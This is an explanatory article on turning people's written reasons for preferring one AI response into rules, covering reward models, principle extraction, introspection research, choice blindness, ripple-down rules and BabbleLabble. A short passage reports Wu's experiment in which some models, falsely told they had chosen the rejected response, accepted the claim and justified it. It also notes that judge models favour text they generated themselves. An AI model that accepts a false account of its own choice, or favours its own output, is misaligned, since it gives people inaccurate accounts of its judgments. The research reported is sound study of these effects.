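# Extracting structured knowledge from free-text human explanations to guide model responses

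## What can be extracted from a written explanation?

A language model is a computer program that generates text, a word or part of a word at a time, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Developers improve these models partly by asking people to judge their responses, and many of those people also write down their reasons. This free text is an explanation, which many papers call a rationale or a justification. Researchers have developed methods that turn explanations into rules, themes and definitions, which then guide what a model writes for other people and other questions.

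In an invented example, a customer asks a shop's chatbot when a refund will arrive. Response A opens with three sentences about how much the shop cares for its customers and gives the date at the end. Response B gives the date first, then adds that refunds to gift cards take longer. A reviewer picks B and writes: "B is better. A grandstands. Give the refund date first, then the exception."

### Choices, scores and prompts

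Without the comment, the reviewer's pick is a preference pair, which consists of two responses to one prompt (the text a model receives) and a label showing which one a person preferred. Preference pairs are the data used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a model to answer questions. They then collect preference pairs and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. In the last step, the first model generates many responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

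The standard reward model rests on a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model. If A scores $r_A$ and B scores $r_B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers B is

$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_B - r_A)}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a two-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a chance of about 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change these probabilities. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In the refund case, it trains the reward model to score B above A but doesn't use the reviewer's comment.

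Training of this kind changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Further training of an already trained model is called fine-tuning. Changing the prompt leaves the weights as they were. If someone types "give the refund date first" above the customer's question, the next response may improve. But a prompt is gone once the task changes, as Fan, He and colleagues (2026) write in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. Software can get round this by saving the text and inserting it again next time. Weights can also change without a training run. In an experiment from the same paper, a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them itself and became 6.6 percentage points more accurate on 490 unseen maths problems.

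A language model can also do the reviewer's job, an arrangement known as LLM-as-a-judge. Developers give the model the question, the two responses and written criteria, and it returns a verdict, often with a short justification. Lambert puts the price of one human preference at a dollar or more, and of one from a model at less than a cent. The lower price makes it practical to test an extracted rule on thousands of cases. Judge models also have biases, including one toward text they generated themselves.

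### One choice, many reasons

Suppose the reviewer had picked B and written nothing. B is shorter than A, gives the date earlier, leaves out the sentiment and mentions gift cards. Any of these could account for the choice, and each leads to a different rule. The rules all favor B here but can conflict in other cases. For a customer who must fill in three forms to get the money back, "prefer the shorter response" is bad advice, while "give the date first" may still be good. A reward model has the same problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the score as a single-number explanation of many comparisons, underdetermined wherever data is lacking. Ranking more responses at once doesn't solve this. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that rankings still omit the reasons behind a preference.

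*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) describes a case from HelpSteer2, a public collection of preference pairs. A user wrote "I have a flurk in my glooben!", and both responses politely asked for clarification. The annotator preferred the second, which was longer and named the two words that made no sense, but the annotator's comment was mostly about tone. The first response had asked the user to rephrase "in English", which the annotator found dismissive and "a little snarky". From the choice alone, the obvious guess would be that the annotator wanted detail, and a system could easily have extracted a rule in favour of longer answers.

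There is also some evidence that written feedback contains information a model cannot supply by itself. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had two models revise faulty responses with and without the feedback that users had typed in real conversations. The larger model fixed the problem in 70% of cases without the feedback and 89% with it; the smaller went from 26% to 53%. These figures should be read with caution, because a third model judged each revision by checking it against that same feedback, and its verdicts agreed only weakly with human ones (a Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of 0.24). The judgments were more reliable in a second experiment, where a model planted errors in good responses so that the researchers knew what a correct fix looked like, and kappa was 0.81. Feedback raised the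 smaller model's success rate from 43% to 78%, though a model had written that feedback too.

### What the refund comment contains

The reviewer's three sentences contain at least four things worth extracting. One is a theme, directness. A theme is a concern that recurs across many people's explanations, so a single comment can only suggest one. Confirming this one requires other reviewers to complain about padding or slow openings.

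People rarely write down a rule's scope, which is the set of situations where it applies, including its conditions and exceptions. For example, a reviewer's preference, "Give the refund date first", applies when someone asks about a refund and a date exists, but the reviewer left most of that condition unstated. The reviewer also doesn't say whether the preference extends to delivery dates or to a customer whose refund the shop has refused.

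The preference reflects a reasoning pattern of giving the answer first and the exceptions afterwards. This pattern isn't specific to refunds, and a doctor's letter or a software manual could also follow it.

The word "grandstands" is also ambiguous. To grandstand usually means to show off for an audience, but the reviewer may have meant the declaration of care, its length, or some boast about the shop's service. A system has to identify that a definition is missing and obtain one before it can detect grandstanding elsewhere.

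Simpler kinds of explanation would lose most of this. *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* (Hartmann and Sonntag, 2022) compares free text with highlights, where a person only marks the words that mattered. In one example, a sentence about a blond child is paired with the claim that the child has brown hair. Highlighting picks out "blond" and "brown", while the free-text explanation says that a blond child would not have brown hair. In the refund case, highlighting A's opening would show where the problem is but not what it is. Free text also has weaknesses, and the survey mentions that human explanations are often incomplete and subjective.

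### From comment to rule

Most methods follow much the same sequence. They collect explanations, split them into points, generalise the points, merge duplicates, test the results on other cases, apply them, and revise them when they fail.

What researchers collect depends on what they ask for. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, asked three to five people per pair of responses to write 10 to 50 words each, and gathered more than 40,000 pairs this way. Under the annotation guidelines in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), annotators write one to three sentences on the dominant reason, so an annotator with two objections would probably record one. Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026), in *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, asked 411 finance professionals what they liked in their preferred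 response and what would make it better. This produced 3,853 critiques, which include complaints about the preferred responses as well as praise. Users also give feedback in ordinary conversations without being asked, but it needs sorting. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to select the feedback that should apply to everyone asking the same question, and it kept 47.9%. In one of their examples, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan, which is useful to know about that user but doesn't apply to pasta recipes in general.

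Splitting an explanation produces atomic reasons, each a self-contained point. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for advertisements of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips, with the message that playing in advance relieves stress. An annotator preferred response B, and the explanation was split into four points: A leaves out the product's name, A uses hashtags, A exceeds the limit, and B drops the idea of playing in advance. The last point counts against the preferred response, which no label could express. The researchers used GPT-5 to do the splitting, keeping points tied to evidence and discarding general statements of opinion. That standard would exclude "B is better" and might well exclude "A grandstands", although the latter is the most distinctive thing the reviewer wrote.

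Bell and colleagues have a model rewrite each explanation as one or more principles, which are general instructions in plain language that a model can apply to new cases. The refund comment might become "answer the question before stating exceptions", or it might become "begin every response with a date", which is close to the reviewer's words but useless.

Thousands of comments yield many near-copies, which software can find using text embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, treated as arrows from a common origin. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and near 0 when they have little in common. "Answer first" and "don't bury the main point" share no words but should get similar embeddings. "Date first, then exception" and "exception first,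 then date" may also get similar embeddings, even though the order is reversed. Bell and colleagues group the principles drawn from annotators' comments by a similarity threshold, then have a model summarise the five closest to the centre of each group.

A rule nearly always fits the comment it came from, so it needs to be tested on cases that played no part in the extraction. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) defines two measures for this. A model reads a principle and a preference pair, and votes for A, B, or "not applicable". Coverage is the share of pairs where the principle applies, and accuracy is the share of those where the vote matches the person's choice. If the refund rule applied to 40 pairs in 1,000 and matched the human choice in 30 of them, its coverage would be 4% and its accuracy 75%.

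Clifford and colleagues then revise a middling principle by showing a model some cases where it worked and some where it didn't, and asking for a better wording. For the refund rule, a useful failure would be a customer whose purchase is not refundable at all. In that case the exception is the answer, so it should come first.

### Where the result goes

An extracted rule can end up in a program, a prompt, a training reward or a personal rule store.

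The program is the oldest of these forms. Hartmann and Sonntag describe it as the dominant way of learning from free text at the time of their survey. A parser translates the explanation into labeling functions, which are small programs that label an example or abstain. A function for the refund rule might abstain if the customer's message doesn't mention a refund, and otherwise check for a date in the first sentence of the response. It would give the same result every time, but it would accept any date, even an irrelevant one such as the date the shop was founded.

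A rule in a prompt stays in ordinary words, which the model interprets anew for each case. This handles unusual cases better but makes the outcome less predictable.

Using an extracted rule as a training reward builds its effect into the model's weights, so it affects every user. Wang, Liu and colleagues calculate the reward by multiplying two scores, one for picking the response people preferred and one for listing the reasons people gave, so a correct pick with none of those reasons gets no reward. *AutoRule* (2025) also uses extracted rules as rewards.

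A rule store keeps rules outside the model and supplies them in later tasks. The vegan user's request belongs in a personal rule store. *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026) describes such a system, which saves feedback in memory for reuse.

How much of a person's judgment can be extracted depends on the form it is extracted into. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) modelled the same preferences as programs, as written criteria combined with programs, and as models trained directly on the texts and choices, across 42 prediction tasks such as whether a paper wins a prize. They estimate that people's shared preferences are at least 85% articulable in coding, maths, journalism and law, and 61% to 85% in a group of fields that includes creative writing and peer review. Algorithms derived the written criteria from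 recorded choices rather than from people's comments, so the figures estimate how much of people's preferences could be put into words, and a hurried reviewer's explanation will include less.

### Reasons written by people and by models

Many experiments in this field use no human explanations. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) gave GPT-4o a question, two responses and the user's choice in each of 18,319 cases, then asked it for the user's reason, so only the choices came from people. The prompt in *From Weights to Words* (2026) asks a model to imagine a large, diverse group of people and propose reasons for preferring either side. *AutoRule* extracts rules from text in which a model reasons toward a judgment. In the tests for *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool*, a version of Anthropic's Claude gives the feedback in place of a person. The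 HelpSteer3 project, by contrast, prohibited its annotators from using language models.

Wang, Liu and colleagues measured how closely models' reasons match human ones. They had 19 models judge preference pairs and list five reasons for each, then calculated the share of the human annotators' points that the lists recovered, matching each model reason to at most one human point. The best models reached about 0.4. In the advertising case, OpenAI's o3-mini picked the same response as the annotator but praised the emoji and recovered none of the annotator's four points, while the larger o3 recovered three. The measure is a little harsh, because some human lists have seven points and five reasons cannot cover them all. It also treats the annotators' written reasons as the standard, though these may not be what led to their choices. Even so, 0.4 is low enough that a result obtained with model-written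 reasons should not be treated as a result about human ones.

Human-written reasons are not better for every purpose. Ling and colleagues had a model revise financial briefs in two ways, once using professionals' written critiques and once using only their votes, from which it had to infer the criticism. A separate group of 100 professionals, judging blind, rated the two sets of revisions about equally overall, and both above the original responses that the first group had ranked highest. The written critiques led to more improvements specific to finance, while the version with only the votes was better at finding and cutting irrelevant material.

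## Do the reasons people write match what moved them?

The reviewer in the refund example chose response B and wrote "A grandstands. Give the refund date first, then the exception." This comment can serve as evidence that A's opening put the reviewer off and caused the choice. It can also serve as a justification, a claim that the opening makes A the worse response, whatever the reviewer was reacting to, or as an instruction for future responses. If the reviewer really picked B because it was shorter, the comment would be wrong about the cause, but A's opening could still be a fault, and the shop might still want the date first.

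Predicting a reviewer's next choice requires knowing what caused the earlier ones, but a system that extracts rules mostly needs the instruction in the reviewer's explanation. That instruction can still be useful when the reviewer is wrong about what caused their choice, though some errors of this kind do undermine it.

### What people report about causes

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, made the classic case against trusting people's accounts of why they did something. In one study they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers suggested it, nearly everyone denied it.

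In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later answered questions such as "name a detergent". Learning the pair "ocean–moon" made them more likely to answer "Tide". Across eight such cues, the share of students giving the intended answer rose from 10% to 20%. They explained their answers with remarks like "My mother uses Tide", which may well be true without being why the word came to mind. (The 10% also means that about half of them would have given the answer anyway, and their explanations could be right.)

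The study closest to annotation used a filmed interview with a teacher. Half the viewers saw him behave warmly and half saw him behave coldly, while his appearance, mannerisms and accent stayed essentially the same. Most viewers of the cold version found all three irritating. Viewers said that this had lowered their opinion of him, but in fact disliking him had made these traits seem irritating. An annotator who dislikes a response overall could likewise mark down its tone and then give the tone as the reason for disliking it.

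Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly cause it, using ideas they share with everyone around them, rather than by looking back at their own thinking. If so, outsiders should identify the causes just as well. Nisbett and Bellows tested this with a job application that varied in five respects, such as whether the applicant had superb academic credentials or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants judged the applicant and said how much each detail had influenced them. Other people, who never saw the application, guessed how much each detail would influence such judgments. For judgments of intelligence, participants' reports correlated 0.94 with the real effects, and the outsiders' guesses correlated 0.98. For likeability, sympathy and flexibility, participants' correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.14, and the outsiders did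 about as badly.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Each is based on only five points, one per detail, so a measured correlation of 0.11 is compatible with almost any true value. A later reanalysis of the same data concluded instead that participants did have access to their own reasoning. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively, that participants may have picked up on what the experimenters expected, and that the comparison with outsiders was confounded. Participants and outsiders could also name the same cause because the participants knew it and the outsiders guessed correctly.

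Nisbett and Wilson had already conceded that the stocking shoppers may have denied the influence of position to avoid looking silly, and that the studies don't show that people could never be accurate. They expected accurate reports where the real influence is both noticeable and plausible. A broken character limit is both, so an annotator who cites one is probably right about the cause. A response's position on the screen is neither, so when it decides a choice, the annotator's explanation will be about something else. Annotation projects can randomise positions so that neither response gains in the long run, but this doesn't correct the explanations.

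If outsiders did as well as the people themselves, a model could guess annotators' reasons and nobody would need to collect them. The models that Wang, Liu and colleagues tested missed most of the annotators' points, which suggests that annotators write things an outsider wouldn't guess. But two annotators might not match each other much better.

### Defending a choice nobody made

The stocking experiment shows that a group's explanations were wrong, but not which people gave wrong ones. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to identify individual errors. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed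 the swap at once in 46 of 354 such trials, or 13%. Including swaps they identified only afterwards, they detected at most 26%. Of the participants who noticed nothing, 84% believed they would have spotted a swap.

When the photograph they had chosen was swapped for the one they had rejected, some people explained their choice by praising features that only the rejected face had. Raters who didn't know which photographs had been swapped found the explanations for swapped photographs as detailed, emotional and confident as the others. Johansson and colleagues call the effect choice blindness, and they raise the possibility that people invent ordinary explanations in the same way. The similarity doesn't prove this, but it means that a filter that keeps the most specific or confident explanations won't remove the invented ones.

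Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, used the same trick in preference annotation. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. For four of the pairs, the page that asked for a justification displayed the rejected response under the words "You selected this response as the better one." Participants did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps. When asked to compare two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star, one participant chose a hedged answer that mentioned the planet Venus. The next page showed the other response, which called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". Other justifications fitted the response that the person had originally chosen, so the original choice sometimes affected the justification even when the person did not object.

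Wu's result does not show that 91% of ordinary explanations are invented. The justification page hid the other response, and an annotator who could still see both would be much more likely to notice a swap. A swap counted as noticed only if the participant wrote that this was not the response they had picked, so a complaint about its quality didn't count. Participants also agreed with the existing labels on these pairs only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, so many of them may have had no firm preference.

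In other studies, detection rates depend heavily on when researchers ask. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, a replication in Singapore, people noticed 16.9% of swaps at once, close to the original figure. But after a general question about problems at the end, 24 of the 32 participants had reported something. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, the rate was 18.9% of swaps when counting only immediate detection and 60.9% when counting detection at any point. Detection also varies with the material. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports rates of 34% for neutral faces and 18% for sad ones.

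Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, argue that many people notice the swap and keep quiet. They tested 64 people in two experiments, with eight swapped pictures each, and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. Pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not the person reported anything. The researchers also used a memory test and a questionnaire to find swaps that people had noticed but not mentioned. A wide pupil doesn't prove conscious awareness, and some comparisons rest on few people. In the first experiment, only 11 had usable data for swaps they never reported. Still, the combined results make it hard to argue that everyone who stays silent has been fooled.

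This is good news about self-knowledge, but it helps little in interpreting written explanations, because someone who notices the error and politely justifies the wrong picture writes much the same text as someone who doesn't notice it.

Choice blindness therefore threatens explanations both as reports of causes and as justifications, since people defend a response they had just judged to be worse. Instructions are less affected. For example, "Be specific and accurate" is sound advice even though the response that prompted it was wrong about Lucifer. But rules about which good quality should take priority become unreliable. The participant first preferred a cautious answer to a crisp one, then defended the crisp one, so a rule based on that defense would reverse the original preference. The rule might still predict the person's next choice, however. Wu cites a later experiment by Johansson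 and colleagues in which the swaps carried over into people's subsequent choices.

Models used in place of reviewers have a similar problem. Wu asked 15 models to choose between responses, then calmly and falsely told them they had picked the one they rejected and asked them to elaborate. Nine models almost never accepted the false statement while their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. When the conversation contained only their choice, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 51.7% of the false statements, up from 1.5%, although six models still caught nearly all of them.

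### When writing reasons changes the choice

Writing down reasons before choosing can change what people choose. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) showed 43 students five posters, two of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh and three humorous ones. Half the students first wrote why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others wrote about their studies and career plans. Everyone could then take a poster home. Of the students who had not analysed the posters, 95% took a painting, compared with 64% of those who had. In a phone call about three and a half weeks later, the students who had written reasons were less satisfied with their posters.

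Wilson and colleagues think the appeal of the humorous posters was easier to put into words. The students who gave reasons found about twice as many things to like in those posters as to dislike, although almost nobody in the other group wanted one. These students then adopted the opinion their words implied. Later the effect of those words wore off and their usual taste returned.

The opinions in the students' written reasons correlated 0.93 with their ratings of the posters. They matched because the explanation had shaped the judgment, not because the data were good, as such a close match would ordinarily suggest. The explanation was therefore a fairly accurate report of the cause, but it was a bad guide to choosing posters, since a shop that stocked them according to those reasons would have pleased the students that day but disappointed them within a month.

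The experiment was small, and the gap in choices comes from a handful of students. An earlier study, *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), similarly found that students who analysed why they liked certain strawberry jams agreed less with expert tasters than students who didn't. Wilson and colleagues don't expect analysing reasons to do harm in every case. They give the example of a can opener, whose good points are few and easy to name. They also suspected that people who know a subject well are less easily misled by the reasons they give, and the poster results were consistent with this but inconclusive.

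People who collect annotations tend to take the opposite view. Wang, Liu and colleagues write that having to give reasons makes annotators consider the context and trade-offs more carefully, which makes their labels more reliable. They cite earlier annotation work, including the HelpSteer3 project, rather than a test of their own. A direct test would randomly assign annotators to explain their choices or not, then check a month later which group was more likely to stand by those choices. Wu goes further and suggests that annotators state their criteria before they choose, which is close to what the poster students did.

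Both sides could be right about different material. When an annotator checks whether an advertisement stays under 100 characters, writing a reason forces them to count. When they choose between two poems, having to write a reason may push them toward the one whose qualities are easier to name. This fits the estimate by Spangher and colleagues that people can articulate less of their shared preferences in creative writing than in coding or maths. For poems, it would be safer to record the choice first and ask for the reason afterwards.

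A second reply to the psychologists accepts most of their findings. A reason can be worth following even if it didn't cause the choice. A teacher who marks down an essay for lack of evidence may really have been put off by the handwriting, but students can fairly expect the teacher to reward evidence next time. The important question is then whether the person endorses the standard on reflection, and a project can ask them. When Bell and colleagues asked people to compare two lists of principles, people preferred the one drawn from written reasons to the one inferred from choices alone. The preferred list also drew on people's general statements of what they wanted from AI, so the preference can't be credited to the written reasons alone.

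### One choice, different reasons

People can make the same choice for different reasons, even if they all report those reasons perfectly. Bell and colleagues give a second example from HelpSteer2, in which a user asked the model to explain a topic in depth without naming the topic. Both responses asked which topic the user meant, and one added a long plan for the explanation. The annotator slightly preferred that response because the plan was structured and detailed. In the "flurk" case, the annotator also preferred the longer response, but for its courteous tone.

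The same thing can happen within a single item. In natural language inference, annotators read a sentence and decide whether a claim follows from it, contradicts it, or does neither. In an invented example, the sentence is "A woman carries a guitar onto a stage" and the claim is "She is about to give a concert." Two annotators answer "neither". One writes that the woman may be a stagehand, and the other writes that it may be a rehearsal. Agreement measures would count their answers as a perfect match. But if the claim changes to "She is a musician", the first annotator's reason still supports "neither", while the second annotator may now think it follows.

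Both annotators may be right about what moved them, and both justifications are good. Problems arise when a project reduces them to one instruction, for instance by keeping only the most common reason for each label. Discarding examples on which annotators disagree creates a similar problem. For a test of creative writing, Wang, Liu and colleagues had three people annotate each of 350 examples and removed those on which they disagreed, which left 207. The resulting standard is cleaner but covers only the cases where people's tastes coincide.

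### How the display shapes the comment

What people write also depends on how a system presents its answer. In *What if you said that differently?*, Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2024) showed people wrong answers to reading-comprehension questions, together with the model's reasoning in five formats. These included quotations from the passage, quotations with notes, a step-by-step plan and a tree of yes-or-no questions. Participants wrote 1,045 comments on how to repair the reasoning, without giving away the answer. A model then revised the reasoning and answered again.

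On general questions, comments on the step-by-step plan led to a correct answer 38.6% of the time, compared with 29.7% for comments on bare quotations. On medical questions, which healthcare workers commented on, comments on the plan did worst, at 8.7%, and comments on quotations with notes did best, at 20.4%. Participants found bare quotations the easiest format to comment on, but ease poorly predicted whether a comment worked. The model was GPT-3.5, which is long outdated. The percentages depend on how well it applied comments as well as on the comments themselves, so a newer model might narrow the gaps.

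The comments also differed in content. One medical question asked whether a lack of vitamin D is related to a certain joint disease, and the model had relied on a study with no control group. For four of the formats, the description of the error included that objection or a similar one, such as that many people with low vitamin D may never develop the disease. For the tree, the description mentioned only a wrong inference and a wrong branch, and the control group was mentioned only in response to a prompt for a suggested fix. A system that extracted its rule from that description alone would have learned to take a different branch.

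## How does an explanation become a rule that a computer can run?

Engineers faced this problem in the 1980s when they built expert systems, programs that applied if-then rules drawn from interviews with specialists. One such program, Garvan ES1, added comments to laboratory reports to help family doctors manage their patients. Expert systems were frustrating to maintain because a rule written for one patient could lead to wrong conclusions about others.

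Compton and Jansen (1990) thought interviewers were wrong to ask experts for general rules. In *Ripple Down Rules*, Compton sums up their argument that experts cannot explain how they reach a conclusion but can justify it, and that each justification belongs to a particular context. Nisbett and Wilson's experiments are consistent with this, at least for causes that people don't notice. Under Compton and Jansen's approach, experts would correct the program's mistakes as they came up, and each justification would become a rule tied to the case that prompted it.

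### Corrections as exceptions

*Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) illustrates ripple-down rules with an example about identifying animals. The first animal croaks, and the expert adds a rule that anything that croaks is a frog. The second growls and has black spots. The frog rule doesn't cover it, so the expert adds a rule that anything that has black spots and doesn't croak is a leopard. The third croaks, but it also has black spots and short back legs. The program answers "frog", but the expert says it is a toad.

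The program has kept the first frog on file as the frog rule's cornerstone case, the case that led to the rule. The expert now has to name something that distinguishes the toad from that frog. If the expert picks the short back legs, the rules look like this:

- If it croaks, it is a frog.
  - But if its back legs are short, it is a toad.
- If it doesn't croak and has black spots, it is a leopard.

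The old rule stays unchanged, and the first frog is still classified as a frog because it doesn't meet the new condition. The exception applies only to animals that croak, even though nobody wrote that limit into it, so a dachshund isn't classified as a toad. In the refund example, non-refundable purchases would become an exception under "give the date first".

The method protects old answers but doesn't guarantee that the new condition is a good one. If the expert had chosen black spots, which also distinguished the toad from the first frog, the system would have classified the first spotted frog as a toad, and the expert would have had to add another exception. According to Richards, studies found that experts usually needed two or three rules to correct an error.

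Hospitals have used ripple-down rules for decades. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix to a book on the method, describes PEIRS, a system that commented on pathology results at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. A trainee pathologist built about 2,000 rules, all but 200 of them after the system went into routine use. The laboratory issued about 500 reports a day, and about 100 of them carried comments. The hospital stopped using PEIRS because its new information system couldn't send cases to PEIRS.

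Some of the people behind PEIRS then founded Pacific Knowledge Systems, whose customers' rules comment on more than 28 million patient reports a year. A pathologist typically adds a rule in a minute or two. One set grew to 3,000 rules over eight years, taking about 28 hours of work in the first year and about 10 or fewer in each later year. Many of these figures come from the company, in which Compton holds a small stake, and they measure use rather than accuracy. IBM researchers compared the accuracy of several methods for cleaning up Indian street addresses. Ripple-down rules and the statistical methods did about equally well on addresses from the area used to develop them, but the rules did much better on addresses from the whole country.

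The pathologist can create rules so quickly partly because the laboratory data is already in columns, and the pathologist selects the features that matter instead of writing prose. A reviewer's comment on a chatbot is free text, which has to be turned into conditions before a computer can run it as a rule.

### Turning a sentence into a program

Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues (2018), in *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations*, built BabbleLabble, a system that turns explanations into rules a computer can run. It uses them to train a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories. In one task, the classifier has to decide whether two people whose names are highlighted in a news sentence are married. One sentence is about Joan Ridsdale, a payroll administrator who received a €16,000 tax bill when her husband Gordon died. The annotator labels it "true" and explains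 that the phrase "her husband" is within three words of person 2 (Gordon).

A parser converts this explanation into candidate labeling functions. The intended one returns "true" if "her husband" occurs within three words of the second name, and otherwise abstains. The parser uses 200 hand-written templates, which link phrases such as "within three words of" to operations on text, and it can skip words it doesn't recognise. When a phrase has two readings, such as "right before", which could mean "immediately before" or refer to the right-hand side, the parser produces a function for each. From 30 explanations of the spouse task, it produced 156 functions, and only 10% were what the annotator meant.

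BabbleLabble then filters out bad functions. It runs each function on the sentence its explanation was written for and discards it if the result differs from the annotator's label. In one example, "his wife" is to the left of the second name, so the "right-hand side" reading fails. The filter also removes functions that give every sentence the same label and functions that duplicate others. If several functions from one explanation remain, it keeps the one that applies to the fewest sentences. For the spouse task, this left 19 functions, 84% of which matched what the annotators meant.

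BabbleLabble then runs the surviving functions on 22,195 unlabelled examples. Each function votes +1 for married, −1 for not married, or 0 to abstain. In the model that combines the votes, function $i$ has a weight $w_i$, and if its vote is $v_i$, then

$$P(\text{married}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_i w_i v_i}}$$

A weight of 2 corresponds to a function that is right 88% of the time when it votes, and a weight of 0.5 to one that is right 62% of the time. If the better function votes for marriage and the worse one votes against, the sum is 1.5 and the probability of marriage is 82%. The system has no correct answers to calculate these weights from, so it infers them from how often the functions agree. A function that keeps contradicting the others gets a low weight. This can go wrong when several functions make the same mistake, because their agreement then looks like accuracy.

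Finally, BabbleLabble trains an ordinary classifier on these noisy labels. The functions can already vote on a label, but the classifier also learns clues that no explanation mentioned. In another task, deciding whether a chemical causes a disease, it gave a high weight to the phrase "could produce a", although no explanation contained any of those words. It can also classify sentences on which every function abstains.

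### What thirty explanations are worth

Only 8% of the pairs in the spouse task are married, so a program that always answered "no" would be 92% accurate and useless. Researchers therefore report F1, which combines two other measures. Precision is the share of the program's "married" answers that are right, and recall is the share of the married couples that it finds. F1 is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

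A program with 90% precision and 10% recall has an F1 of only 18%, although the ordinary average of the two is 50%. The program that always answers "no" has an F1 of zero.

Hancock and colleagues compared 30 explanations with various numbers of plain labels. The third task in the table concerns interactions between proteins.

| Task | F1 from 30 explanations | F1 from 30 labels | Labels needed to do better |
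|---|---|---|---|
| Spouse | 50.1 | 15.5 | between 3,000 and 10,000 |
| Disease | 42.3 | 32.1 | between 1,000 and 3,000 |
| Protein | 47.3 | 39.3 | between 150 and 300 |

They describe this as a speed-up of 5 to 100 times, but that figure compares the number of explanations with the number of labels, not the time spent on them. Writing 30 explanations took as long as giving 60 labels, so the gain in annotators' time was about 2.5 to 50 times. The gain also depended on having thousands of unlabelled sentences from the same source. The comparison leaves out the hand-labelled examples that the researchers used to choose settings for all the methods, 2,796 of them in the spouse task. With enough labels, ordinary labelling gave better results in every task.

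Ten graduate students wrote the explanations for the spouse task, and experts in the field wrote those for the protein task. For the disease task, someone translated existing rules from program code into English, so those explanations were unusually easy to turn back into rules.

A simple parser was enough. When the researchers replaced its output with correct functions written by hand, average F1 rose only from 46.6 to 46.8. When they removed the filters instead, it fell to 31.2. The filters catch most misreadings because these either mislabel the example they were meant to explain or give every example the same label. The voting still works despite many of the errors that remain. The misreadings that passed the filters were nearly as accurate as the correct readings, and some were more accurate. One annotator explained a label by saying that "husband" came right before person 1. The function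 that matched this explanation was right 13.6% of the time, while a variant that looked for the word before person 2 was right 66.2% of the time.

That tolerance depends on having many functions and a classifier that averages over them. A shop that extracts one rule from one comment and applies it to every customer has no other rules to average it with, so it must interpret the comment correctly.

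The parser failed mostly on paraphrases, such as "the order of appearance is X, Y" where it expected "X comes before Y". Of the explanations that yielded no correct function, only 4% used a concept the templates didn't cover, such as "the subject of the sentence", and 2% contained a human mistake. Miao and Roy (2025) later used a small set of labelled examples to repair faulty labeling functions, changing their results as little as possible while making each function accurate enough.

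### Explanations without a parser

Someone might conclude that two people are married because they went on a honeymoon. This is a good reason, but it doesn't specify which words should appear where in a sentence. *ExpBERT* (Murty, Koh and Liang, 2020) drops the parser and uses BERT, an early language model further trained on natural language inference, to judge whether each explanation follows from each sentence. BERT produces 768 numbers for every pairing of a sentence with an explanation, and a classifier learns from labelled examples how to use them to make predictions.

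On the spouse task, 40 explanations raised F1 from 52.9 to 63.5. Feeding the same explanations to Hancock and colleagues' parser gave only 53.6, so nearly all of the benefit came from sentences the parser couldn't use. With the explanations, the classifier needed only about 2,000 labelled examples to perform as well as it did with 22,000 examples alone. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, taking a minute or less for each, and an outsider's might be less useful. Replacing the words of each explanation with random ones still raised F1 to 56.4, so about a third of the improvement on this task came from giving the classifier more numbers, whatever the explanations meant. On the disease task, random words gave no improvement.

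However, a person can't interpret the 768 numbers produced for each explanation, whereas they can check whether "her husband" is within three words of a name. Murty and colleagues tried a more readable version that kept only the probabilities from the inference model. This version lost about half of the improvement on the spouse task and most or all of it on the other two.

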